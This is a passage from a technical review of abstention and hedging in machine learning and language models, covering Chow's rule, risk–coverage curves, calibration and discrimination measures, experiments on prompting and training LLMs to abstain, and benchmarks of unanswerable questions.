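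Li and colleagues deal with some kinds of noise by changing what the learner must predict. A learner can't reliably predict the toss of a biased coin, but it can estimate the probability of heads. By their formula, after abstaining on 738 tosses and seeing the results, it can state that probability to within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence. The acceptable set of answers is then a range of probabilities.

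The true rule may also lie outside the class. If the courier also charges extra for very light parcels, a learner that assumes a single limit will be wrong about them, and more examples of ordinary parcels won't help. The definition by Li and colleagues limits abstentions even then, so the learner can't avoid errors by abstaining indefinitely, but its answers need not be accurate.

*Reliable Agnostic Learning* (Kalai, Kanade and Mansour, 2009) compares the learner with the best reliable classifier in a chosen class. "Agnostic" means that the paper makes no assumption about the truth, which may be noisy and unlike anything in the class. In the fully reliable version, classifiers may answer "+", "−" or "?". The learner may answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, and its share of right answers must be at most ε below that of the best error-free classifier in the class.

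A one-sided version forbids only false positives, such as genuine emails that a filter marks as spam. Kalai, Kanade and Mansour show how to obtain it from any method for ordinary agnostic learning. They randomly relabel slightly less than half of the spam as genuine before training. Calling a spam message "spam" then improves the score only slightly, while calling a genuine message "spam" lowers it as much as before. With ε at 1 percent, one false positive lowers the score as much as 200 missed spam messages. For this to work, the underlying method must be accurate to within ε²/2, which is 0.005 percent here.

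The learner is only guaranteed to match the coverage of the best error-free classifier in the class. If a random 5 percent of labels are wrong, whatever the question, any classifier that answers at all will sometimes disagree with the labels. The only error-free classifier is then the one that always outputs "?", and a learner that matches it may have no coverage. Kalai, Kanade and Mansour therefore also define a tolerant version, in which the user sets the permitted rates of false positives and false negatives, and the learner must come close to the best accuracy possible within those limits.

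### Questions unlike the training data

The agreement rule still makes no errors on unfamiliar kinds of question, because its proof doesn't depend on where questions come from. But its guarantee of coverage no longer applies. If a learner accepts a small error rate, anyone who finds one wrong answer can keep asking the same question, as a spammer might keep sending an image that gets past a filter, and raise the error rate to 100 percent.

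*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows the test questions to come from any source. It shows that a learner then needs both the option to abstain and a batch of test questions, without answers, before it decides which to decline. In the case of the courier's band of weights, where no example had the extra charge, the agreement rule had to abstain on every new weight. A learner with the batch can abstain only on parcels in gaps between example weights that contain more than, say, three test parcels, and predict the normal price for the rest. The band must lie within a single gap, so the learner makes at most three errors.

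Their general method first trains an ordinary classifier h. It then looks for a rival, meaning another classifier in the class that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test questions. If it finds one, it declines every question on which the two disagree, and it repeats the search until no such rival remains. At that point h gives wrong answers to at most a fraction ε of the test questions, because otherwise the correct classifier would be such a rival. The method never declines a training question, so it will decline few new questions from the same source. In effect, it relaxes the agreement rule by ignoring rivals that would change few answers.

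The guarantee holds for any class with a finite VC dimension d, the measure of how flexibly a class can divide questions. With n training examples and n test questions, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the test source is at most 2ε\* and the abstention rate on the training source is at most ε\*, where

ε\* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

For d = 10, a million examples and a confidence of 95 percent, ε\* is about 3.4 percent, so the bound on errors is 6.8 percent. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes the total of errors and abstentions can shrink no faster than √(d/n), whereas ordinary learning, where test questions come from the same source as the training data, achieves roughly d/n. If noise makes even the best hypothesis err on a share η of questions, no method can guarantee a total below the order of √η, so noise of 1 percent can lead to a total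 of roughly 10 percent.

The definition directly limits abstentions only on questions like those in training. This implies a looser limit on the test questions, which is ε\* plus the total variation distance between the training and test sources. That distance is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common, in which case the learner may decline every test question. For a medical system trained on lung scans from before 2019, abstaining on scans that show COVID-19 would be the right response, but a user who needs a diagnosis would not get one.

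The limit on errors is also a rate per question. If the learner answers only 10 percent of the test questions and gets 6.8 percent of all the questions wrong, it meets the guarantee even though 68 percent of its answers are wrong. This can't happen in perfect learning, because an error rate of zero per question is also zero per answer.

Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, study a learner that must respond to each question as it arrives. Most questions come from a fixed source, but an adversary can insert others, and the learner never finds out which ones were inserted. After each response, it sees the right answer. Wrong answers always count against it, but abstentions count only on questions from the fixed source.

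Earlier work showed that a learner that knows the source of the ordinary questions can keep the combined count after T questions to the order of d² log T. Edelman and Goel prove that, without this knowledge, the count must grow at least as fast as √T for some classes, even when d is 1. In their construction, the questions come in about √T blocks, and only one block, picked at random, is ordinary. The blocks look alike to the learner, so each abstention has about a 1/√T chance of counting against the learner. Answering carries a similar risk, because almost all the answers in each block are "no" and the learner can't predict the rare "yes". Over a million questions, the combined count is therefore on the order of 1,000, whether the learner answers or abstains.

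## Selective prediction

A combined count of mistakes and abstentions, like the one Edelman and Goel use, treats the two as equally bad, which is true of few real uses. A wrong guess in a pub quiz carries no penalty, while a pharmacist might prefer ten abstentions to one wrong dose. Selective prediction allows some errors. The user sets the penalty for an error, and the problem is to decide when the system should answer given that penalty.

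### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention scores zero. If a system has probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

which is above zero exactly when

p > L / (1 + L)

The system should answer above this threshold and abstain below it.

| Cost of a wrong answer, L | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
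|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule of this kind for pattern-recognition machines. In the version that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives, wrong answers and abstentions each carry a penalty, and the machine abstains when the expected penalty for answering exceeds the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and d for an abstention, the machine answers when 1 − p is below d. Setting d to 1/(1 + L) gives the rule above. A grader can get the same threshold by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention, where t = L/(1 + L). At L = 3, an abstention earns three-quarters of a point.

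When L is zero, the threshold is also zero. A one-in-365 guess at a birthday then scores better on average than "I don't know", and abstaining can never beat guessing. A grader who sets L to zero therefore treats abstentions as wrong answers. As L grows without limit, the threshold approaches 100 percent and the system may answer only when it is certain, which is the standard that the agreement rule meets. The choice of L is therefore itself a definition of error, and it allows degrees that an acceptable set does not.

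Common scores set L without stating it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that accuracy over all questions treats an abstention the same as a wrong answer, while the hallucination rate treats it the same as a right one. Accuracy minus hallucination rate corresponds to L = 1, with an abstention scored halfway between a right answer and a wrong one. They imagine one model that answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of those right, and another that answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent of those right. The first has the lower hallucination rate, 0.05 percent against 8, and the second has the higher accuracy, 72 percent against 4.95. Neither score shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also be right 99 percent of the time if it gave only its most confident answers.

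### The risk–coverage curve

A fairer comparison looks at every level of coverage. The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate per answer when a system gives only its most confident answer, then its two most confident, and so on. In the following example, the system can answer six of ten questions correctly.

| Answers given | Last one added | Wrong so far | Error rate per answer | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
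|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | right | 0 | 0% | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | wrong | 1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | right | 1 | 20% | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | right | 1 | 17% | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | wrong | 2 | 29% | 3 | −1 |
| 8 | right | 2 | 25% | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | wrong | 3 | 33% | 3 | −3 |
| 10 | wrong | 4 | 40% | 2 | −6 |

At L = 3, the best policy is to give three answers. At L = 1, it is to give six or eight.

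The area under the curve summarises the error rate across all coverage levels in one number, and lower is better. With ten questions, the area is roughly the average of the error-rate column, 0.19. If the system had ranked all six right answers above the four wrong ones, the area would have been 0.11, and a random ranking would average 0.40.

The area doesn't depend on L, which helps when L isn't known in advance. But it mixes two abilities, because a system can reduce it by ranking its answers better or by getting more of them right.

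### Calibrated confidence and discrimination

Suppose a model assigns 75 percent confidence to every answer, and 75 percent of its answers are right. Its confidence is calibrated but doesn't show which answers to withhold. The model should answer every question at L = 1 and none at L = 9. If it withholds half its answers at random, its error rate per question falls from 25 to 12.5 percent because it answers half as many questions, but its error rate per answer stays at 25 percent.

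A second model assigns 100 percent confidence to half its answers and 50 percent to the rest, and its accuracy in each group matches its confidence. Like the first model, it is calibrated and right 75 percent of the time overall. At L = 9, it gives only the half with 100 percent confidence and makes no errors.

The second model has better discrimination. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model's AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The second model's is 0.83, the same as that of the ranking in the ten-question table.

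A model can also discriminate well without being calibrated. If it assigns 99 percent confidence to its right answers and 98 percent to its wrong ones, it ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but it will still answer every question at a threshold of 90 percent. Developers can fix this by grading a sample of answers and replacing each score with the share of answers at that score that were right. This recalibration keeps the order of the scores, so it can't help the model that is 75 percent sure of everything.

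Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, measured both properties in Qwen3-14B, an openly available model. They asked the model whether each of its answers was true and used the probability it gave to "True" as the score. Recalibration on 500 questions reduced the mean squared error of these probabilities from 0.314 to 0.189 but left the AUROC at 0.779.

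Attempting the right share of questions does not show that a model can tell which ones it can solve, either. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to choose, before attempting a maths question, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. One model, trained on worked explanations, chose to solve 82.4 percent of questions and was able to solve 81.8 percent, but only 79.0 percent of its choices were correct. By these figures, it passed 176 of every 1,000 questions to the stronger system and could have solved about 102 of them. If it had attempted every question, 81.8 percent of its choices would have been correct. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct choices, raised the share of correct choices to 87.8 percent.

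### Telling a model the price

The simplest way to apply Chow's rule is to put the threshold in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports a test in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75 and 90 percent, though, all four scored worse than a system that always abstains.

Moon then separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of offering abstention as a reply. The main experiment used 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75 percent, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent lowered the rate by 0.8 points. Without it, the models also abstained less at the higher threshold.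 On 40 percent of questions, one model answered at a stricter threshold after abstaining at a looser one.

The models might have failed because they could not estimate how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon gave them the probability that a proposed answer was right and asked whether to submit that answer. On a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the models averaged 0.037. Two larger models scored 0.46 and 0.31 on this test, but a higher threshold still barely changed how often they withheld their own answers.

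These models often abstained too much. With the extra line and a threshold of 50 percent, they answered only 7 percent of questions. A filter outside the model, which applied the threshold to recalibrated confidence scores, let through 46 percent of the answers, and 71 percent of those were right. The filter had an advantage because Moon calibrated it on graded answers to the same set of questions. When Moon calibrated it on one set and applied it to a harder one, the filter did worse than the extra line at the 75 percent threshold.

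Other experiments found models abstaining too rarely or too often. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models almost never abstained, even when penalties made frequent abstention the best policy. In a test that Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of questions when the threshold was only 10 percent. Prompt wording may explain much of this variation. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, given a prompt that worked for GPT-4o, abstained on under 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt to find one that worked better.

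### Training the model or filtering its answers

If prompts are unreliable, developers can train a model to abstain or leave the decision to a separate filter. Terven and colleagues compared these approaches at thresholds of 65 and 85 percent. For the first, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers, penalised wrong ones and gave zero for "IDK". For the second, they left the answering model unchanged and trained a second copy, the selector, to predict whether a proposed answer to a question was right. The selector learned from labelled right and wrong answers. Having both kinds of label also removes the obstacle in Karbasi and colleagues' theorem on detecting hallucinations.

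On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the filter based on the model's own recalibrated score answered 20.2 percent of questions, and 23.0 percent of those answers were wrong. The selector answered 30.9 percent, and 14.5 percent of its answers were wrong. At the 65 percent threshold, both answered about 40 percent of questions, and the selector's error rate was still lower, at 16.2 percent against 23.0 percent. Its advantage therefore came from telling right answers from wrong ones more accurately, as well as from answering a different share of questions.

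The reinforcement learning gave no consistent gain. One difficulty, according to Terven and colleagues, is that the training method compares the rewards of several replies to the same question. If every reply is an answer, changing the threshold changes all the rewards by the same amount, so the comparison cancels out the change. The model therefore learns about the threshold only from questions on which it abstains in some of its replies.

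Zhang and colleagues asked what abstention training adds when it works. If two systems give the same number of answers, one can make fewer errors only by producing better answers or by withholding more of the wrong ones. Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong. It withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong, so 16 of the 70 answers it gives are wrong, an error rate of 23 percent. If training also corrects five of those errors, the rate falls to 16 percent, though the model abstains no better than before.

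They applied this split to TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards right answers with +1, abstentions with 0 and errors with −1. Averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3 percent of the answers TruthRL withheld would have been wrong. Filtering the untrained model's answers by semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question several times, did just as well, at 84.6 percent. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

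Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy and added a filter that uses the model's internal activity. At the same coverage, this combination had an error rate per answer 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's on average, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The whole advantage came from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, its error rate was 0.3 points higher. The filter has a practical benefit on all three models, because a user can adjust coverage by moving its threshold. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

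A system can also apply Chow's rule while it is still working on a problem. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a small network to estimate, after each piece of text, the chance that the final answer would be right. The system stops and abstains when the estimate falls below the reward for abstaining. On hard maths problems from OlympiadBench, Phi-3 was right 16 percent of the time without abstaining. When it abstained on 90 percent of the problems, 64 percent of its answers were right, compared with 34 percent for other methods. It therefore gave about six right answers per 100 problems, roughly ten fewer than without abstaining.

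### Questions with no answer

These experiments all used questions that have right answers. Other studies test whether models decline questions that nobody could answer as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. One example asks how much medicine to give a dog but leaves out the dog's weight, which the dose depends on.

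Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, trained to write out long chains of thought, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24 percent less on average when abstention was right, even on maths and science questions. Letting one of them reason at greater length improved its accuracy but left its abstention unchanged or made it worse. The models' reasoning often included expressions of doubt but ended in a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards clear-cut correct answers. If such training scores an abstention no higher than a wrong answer, it trains the model at L = 0.

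Later work supports the finding. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that reasoning models abstained worse than their ordinary versions, and that their reasoning was at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Rewarding efficient reasoning improved abstention. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models carry internal signs that a problem has no solution but still fail to abstain.

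Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such signs in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each model's strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention, just before it wrote its first word. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but the tendency to answer was still stronger on 27 percent of the unanswerable questions.

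Researchers traced the difference to a small part of each model, typically about 5 percent of its components. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the result. Moderately strengthening the second group reduced wrongful answers from 29.6 to 19.7 percent but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0 to 41.5 percent, much as moving a threshold would. A small network that read the components separately did better, raising the share of correct decisions from 69 to 81 percent and cutting wrongful abstentions to 12.7 percent. The models therefore hadn't used all the useful information in these components when making their own decisions.

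Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested 21 models on invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and ran six of them on the full set of over 60,000. Those six answered as if the thing were real in 16.2 percent of cases when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4 percent when asked what it meant. For invented terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 2.8 percent on the first question to 35.0 percent on the second. A model can therefore have the information it needs to abstain but fail to use it when a question assumes the thing exists.

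Reasoning models also did badly here, although Jung and Gonen did not compare them with matched non-reasoning versions. More reasoning reduced the errors of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, but that result covers only replies that reached a final answer. With more reasoning, the model often ran out of space before reaching one.

### What each study counted as an error

| Study | What counted as an error | Result of always abstaining |
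|---|---|---|
| Terven and colleagues | An answer that doesn't exactly match a listed one | A score of zero |
| Zhang and colleagues | An answer that a language model judged wrong | No error rate per answer |
| Davidov and colleagues | A wrong final answer to a maths problem | The fixed reward for abstaining |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | A direct answer to an unanswerable question | A perfect main score |
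| Jung and Gonen | Any reply about an invented thing that doesn't abstain | A perfect main score |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Answering an unanswerable question, or abstaining on an answerable one | Wrong on every answerable question |
| Yang and colleagues | Passing on a solvable question, or keeping an unsolvable one | Wrong on every solvable question |

Some apparent disagreements come from different definitions of error. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, training for accuracy helped because it turned wrong answers into right ones. Unanswerable questions have no right answer, so the same training can improve a model's score on answerable questions and worsen its score on unanswerable ones.

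Because constant abstention earns a perfect main score, it is also hard to tell from that score whether a model can distinguish questions it should answer from those it shouldn't, or simply abstains often. Kirichenko and colleagues found that it was generally rare for models to abstain when they should have answered. In PhantomBench, several of the models that abstained most on invented things also abstained more on common real ones.

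Abstention rates from different studies are not comparable, because the studies also differ in what they count as an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues include caveats and partial answers. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies classed as abstentions and found false claims about related matters in 17 percent of them. The hallucination rate does not include these false claims. For one model in Moon's study, a grader that judged the whole reply counted 20 percent of replies as abstentions, while a rule that checked only the first sentence counted 1 percent.

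Differences within a study are more robust to grading mistakes. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 replies and found that 40 of the 62 that exact matching had marked wrong were right. They did not choose the replies to be representative, so these figures don't give an overall rate of grading mistakes. Correcting the labels changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA only from 0.0183 to 0.0180 points per question. Grading doesn't explain the weak abstention of reasoning models either, because it appeared in studies with different graders and questions.

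### Whether the model could have abstained

It is easy to make a model abstain, but the argument by Kalai and colleagues that errors are not inevitable requires the model to abstain when it is uncertain and answer otherwise. The confidence signals in these studies predict correctness much better than chance but far from perfectly, so a system that uses them to remove errors also discards some correct answers.

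On TriviaQA, when Terven and colleagues told Qwen3-14B the threshold and let it decide whether to answer, it gave about 45 right and 34 wrong answers per 100 questions. With the selector, the system gave about 26 right and between four and five wrong. The selector therefore prevented about 30 errors and lost about 19 right answers, a net gain if L is above roughly 0.64. A user with such an L would have benefited from abstentions that the model did not make on its own.

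Abstaining helped much less on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. The selector, trained only on TriviaQA, answered 9.5 percent of them, and 43 percent of those answers were wrong by exact matching. Every method scored lower than abstaining on every question would have. Most of the evidence comes from open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose signals may be better. The models in these experiments could have abstained on any one of their errors, but to avoid all of them they would also have had to withhold many right answers, sometimes nearly all of them on unfamiliar questions.

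## Hedged answers

Instead of withholding a doubtful answer, a model could give it and add that it is unsure. The person who asked for the birthday then gets "probably in March". The birthday is 12 October, so March is wrong, and a grader has to decide whether the reply is wrong too. Researchers have used or proposed four rules:

- Grade the claim alone. The grader ignores "probably" and marks "in March" wrong.
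- Exempt hedged claims. The word "probably" protects the reply, whatever comes after it.
- Grade the probability. The grader reads "probably" as a number, such as 70 percent, and penalises a false claim more heavily the higher the number is.
- Grade the match with the model's own uncertainty. The reply is acceptable if the model was about as unsure as it sounded, even though March is wrong.

### Ignoring hedges or exempting them

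In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) graded only the claim in each answer and ignored any hedging. They asked five open models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once without a key detail. One question asked which tribe Geronimo led, and its shorter version asked only "Of which tribe was this chief?" Of about 1,170 answers, 44 percent were wrong. Exempting hedged answers would have lowered the error rate to 33 percent.

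A grader who ignores hedges treats "possibly 3 July" and "3 July" as the same reply. Hedging then can't help a model avoid errors, so the option to hedge doesn't weaken the impossibility proofs.

If the grader exempts hedged claims, a model that puts "possibly" before every answer never errs. Like a model that always abstains, it is a counterexample to any impossibility theorem that requires only that the model avoid errors. It is harder to exclude than constant abstention because the model answers every question. Under Imamura's theorem, an error-free system that always halts must leave some settled questions unanswered. The theorem fails if "possibly yes" counts as an answer.

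Kalai and colleagues sort replies into right, wrong and abstained, and leave hedged answers to later work. Their bound on error rates still holds if hedged guesses count as valid, but it no longer rules out any error rate. In the earlier example with 1,000 birthdays, suppose the model puts "possibly" before each guess about the 200 people it doesn't know. Its error rate falls from 19.9 percent to zero, while δ, the measure of mismatch with the training text, stays at zero because the 800 statements it learned keep their probabilities. The bound subtracts the ratio of valid texts to errors, and with 365,000 hedged statements now valid, that ratio is above 1.

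### Grading the probability

If a model hedges every answer in the same way, readers can't use the hedges to tell good answers from bad ones. A scoring rule can penalise this. Suppose a model states a claim with confidence q, and let a be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false. A scoring rule assigns a loss to each combination of q and a. The rule is proper if reporting q = p minimises the expected loss for a claim with probability p of being true. The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, (q − a)².

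| Stated confidence | Loss if the claim is true | Loss if the claim is false | Expected loss if the true chance is 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 95 percent | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.3625 |

A false claim costs two and a half times as much at 95 percent as at 60 percent. In general,

expected loss = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is the loss from reporting the wrong confidence, and it vanishes if the model reports p. The term p(1 − p) is positive whenever the claim is uncertain, whatever the model reports, so some loss is unavoidable when the model lacks the facts. A model can avoid any further loss by reporting an accurate estimate of its reliability, but an inaccurate estimate adds loss even if the model reports it honestly.

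A low Brier loss does not show that a model knows much. A model that picks a random date for an unfamiliar birthday, and correctly reports a confidence of 1/365, has an expected loss of only 0.003. The grader could instead ask for a probability for every date and add up the 365 squared differences. A model that assigns 1/365 to every date would then have a loss of 0.997, while a model that is certain of the right date would have a loss of 0. But *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that listing and scoring every possible answer is usually impractical for a language model.

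They train models on a single answer and a single confidence, with the reward

a − (q − a)²

The Brier term alone would give a perfect score to an answer that is certain to be wrong if the model stated it with 0 percent confidence. The extra point for a right answer removes this incentive. If the model reports its true chance p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

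The method doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. If the logarithmic loss replaces the Brier score, an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.67, or −0.07. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with 0 percent confidence, earns zero, so training would favour the wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works for suitably bounded rules, but the logarithmic loss is unbounded.

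They tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B with questions that require several facts, after removing some of the passages that contained those facts. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, gave an accuracy of 63.0 percent and a calibration error of 0.37. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after sorting answers into groups by confidence. The new reward gave 62.1 percent and 0.03. On other sets of questions, its calibration error averaged 0.21, against 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before either kind of training. An average gap of 21 points is still too large for a user to take the stated confidence literally.

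### Why calibration error does not measure hallucination

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy and suggests that calibration error may indicate hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object that a model that was always wrong would have a calibration error of zero if it stated 0 percent confidence every time. Conversely, a model that was always right but stated 0 percent confidence would have the worst possible calibration error, even though it never hallucinated.

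The objection shows that calibration error cannot be used to count false answers. It is less clear that the always-wrong model is hallucinating. "3 July, with 0 percent confidence" amounts to denying that the birthday is 3 July, and it will not mislead a reader who takes the number seriously. Kalai and colleagues reply that it may be better to withhold such answers, especially from people who ignore warnings about low confidence.

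Calibration error can also reward a model for withholding information. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider a series of claims with different probabilities, all between one-third and two-thirds. A model that reports the true probabilities gives a different number each time, so each claim forms its own group. Each claim is either true or false, so the gap between the reported probability and the outcome is at least one-third in every group. A model that always reports 50 percent has one large group, in which about half the claims are true, so its calibration error is close to zero. Pooling nearby values doesn't remove the incentive. Another measure, U-calibration, rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty, according to *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025).

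Hartline and colleagues built a measure that honest reporting always minimises. It splits the claims at a random confidence level, adds up the differences between confidence and outcome on each side, squares the two totals, and averages over all possible splits. After T claims, a model that reports the true probabilities has an expected score of at most 1/(4T), so its score approaches zero even if every claim is uncertain, unlike its Brier score. But a model that is always wrong at 0 percent confidence still gets a perfect score, so the objection from Kalai and colleagues still applies.

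### Hallucination as confident error

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose calling an error a hallucination only if the model states it without appropriate qualification. They regard a suitably hedged error as a hypothesis for the reader to consider. They use "metacognition" to mean a model's ability to recognise its own uncertainty and act on it. They argue that models have become more accurate mostly by learning more facts, and much less by recognising which facts they don't know. They also conjecture that models may be fundamentally unable to separate all their right answers from their wrong ones.

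One paper uses a simulation of 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, to show how many right answers a model loses when it abstains to avoid errors. The confidence scores are almost perfectly calibrated, but right and wrong answers often have similar scores, which gives an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate from 25 to 5 percent, the model has to discard 52 percent of its right answers. The published studies reviewed in the paper mostly report AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions. At 0.85, the model would still lose about 28 percent of its right answers, and the loss falls below 5 percent only at 0.95 or above.

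The 5 percent in this simulation is an error rate per question. Of every 100 questions, the model answers about 36 correctly and 5 wrongly, and it withholds 59 answers. About 12 percent of the answers it gives are therefore wrong. With the same scores, limiting errors to 5 percent of the answers given would mean discarding about 97 percent of the right answers. Yona, Geva and Matias invented the data to resemble published confidence profiles. The selector that Terven and colleagues tested on TriviaQA discarded a similar share of right answers, which suggests that the scale is realistic.

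With hedging, the model can keep all 75 right answers. To prevent it from hedging everything, Yona, Geva and Matias require faithful uncertainty, which Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, had defined by a formula:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

The average covers all the claims in a reply. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to a claim based only on its wording. Confidence is the share of further answers to the same question, usually 20, that don't contradict the claim. If half of those answers contradict the claim, the model should sound about 50 percent sure.

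The formula doesn't depend on whether an answer is true, so a model that flatly states the same wrong date every time scores a perfect 1. Yona, Geva and Matias consider the goal achievable in principle because a model needs access only to its own state, not to the facts.

Whether this proposal overcomes the impossibility results depends on the kind of error. In the simulation, 25 of every 100 answers are still false, and a grader who ignores hedges will count all of them. To that extent, the proposal relabels errors without removing them. It does more for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. A model that guesses unfamiliar birthdays at random will almost certainly give different dates when asked again, as DeepSeek-V3 did. A faithful model would hedge all of these guesses and still state the dates it knows without qualification.

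The proposal doesn't help with errors that a model makes consistently. Yona, Geva and Matias call these "honest mistakes", still count them as hallucinations, and think that only more knowledge can remove them. The diagonal argument also applies to these mistakes, so the limit on how much an error-free model can answer becomes a limit on how much it can answer confidently.

That limit could be severe. If the model in the simulation stated an answer without hedging only when it had at least a 90 percent chance of being right, it would do so for about nine questions in 100. The other 91 would get hedges of varying strength, and about 67 of those answers would be right and 24 wrong. The model would still be poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and the reader would have to decide which to believe.

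Yona, Geva and Matias acknowledge that better methods might find a reliable signal of truth inside models, which would weaken their case. They doubt that this will happen, because existing detectors work poorly on new kinds of question and models make some errors with high confidence. They also cite the proofs by Xu and colleagues and by Kalai and Vempala, but those proofs don't address how well a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so the conjecture rests on the experiments. Their proposal also has a use that doesn't depend on readers, since a model with a search tool can use its uncertainty to decide when to look something up and how far to trust what it finds.

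### Whether models' words match their uncertainty

In 2024, Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested five models from OpenAI and Google. Their faithfulness score averages evenly over all levels of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. With ordinary prompts, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt asked the models to hedge when unsure, Gemini Ultra scored highest, at 0.70, and most scores stayed below 0.60.

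*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in 16 models. Prompts that told the models to reflect on their confidence improved faithfulness by up to 61 percent. Methods for matching confidence to accuracy sometimes reduced faithfulness, because the two goals conflict when a model is consistently wrong. Such a model would have to sound sure to match its own state, but unsure to match how often it is right.

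Training has worked better than prompting. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) trained models on their own answers with hedges added, without changing which answers the models tended to give. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for reporting its confidence faithfully and for judging how well it had done so. This training raised Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.82 on a revised version of the 2024 score. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 and 0.70, even with the MetaFaith prompts.

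The small Llama model answered only 41 percent of questions correctly, compared with 78 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a high faithfulness score is not evidence of reliable answers. The trained model gave each sentence a number, and a second model turned those numbers into hedges. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also adds hedges by rewriting answers, and it notes that the rewritten answers can be no better calibrated than the confidence signal used to hedge them.

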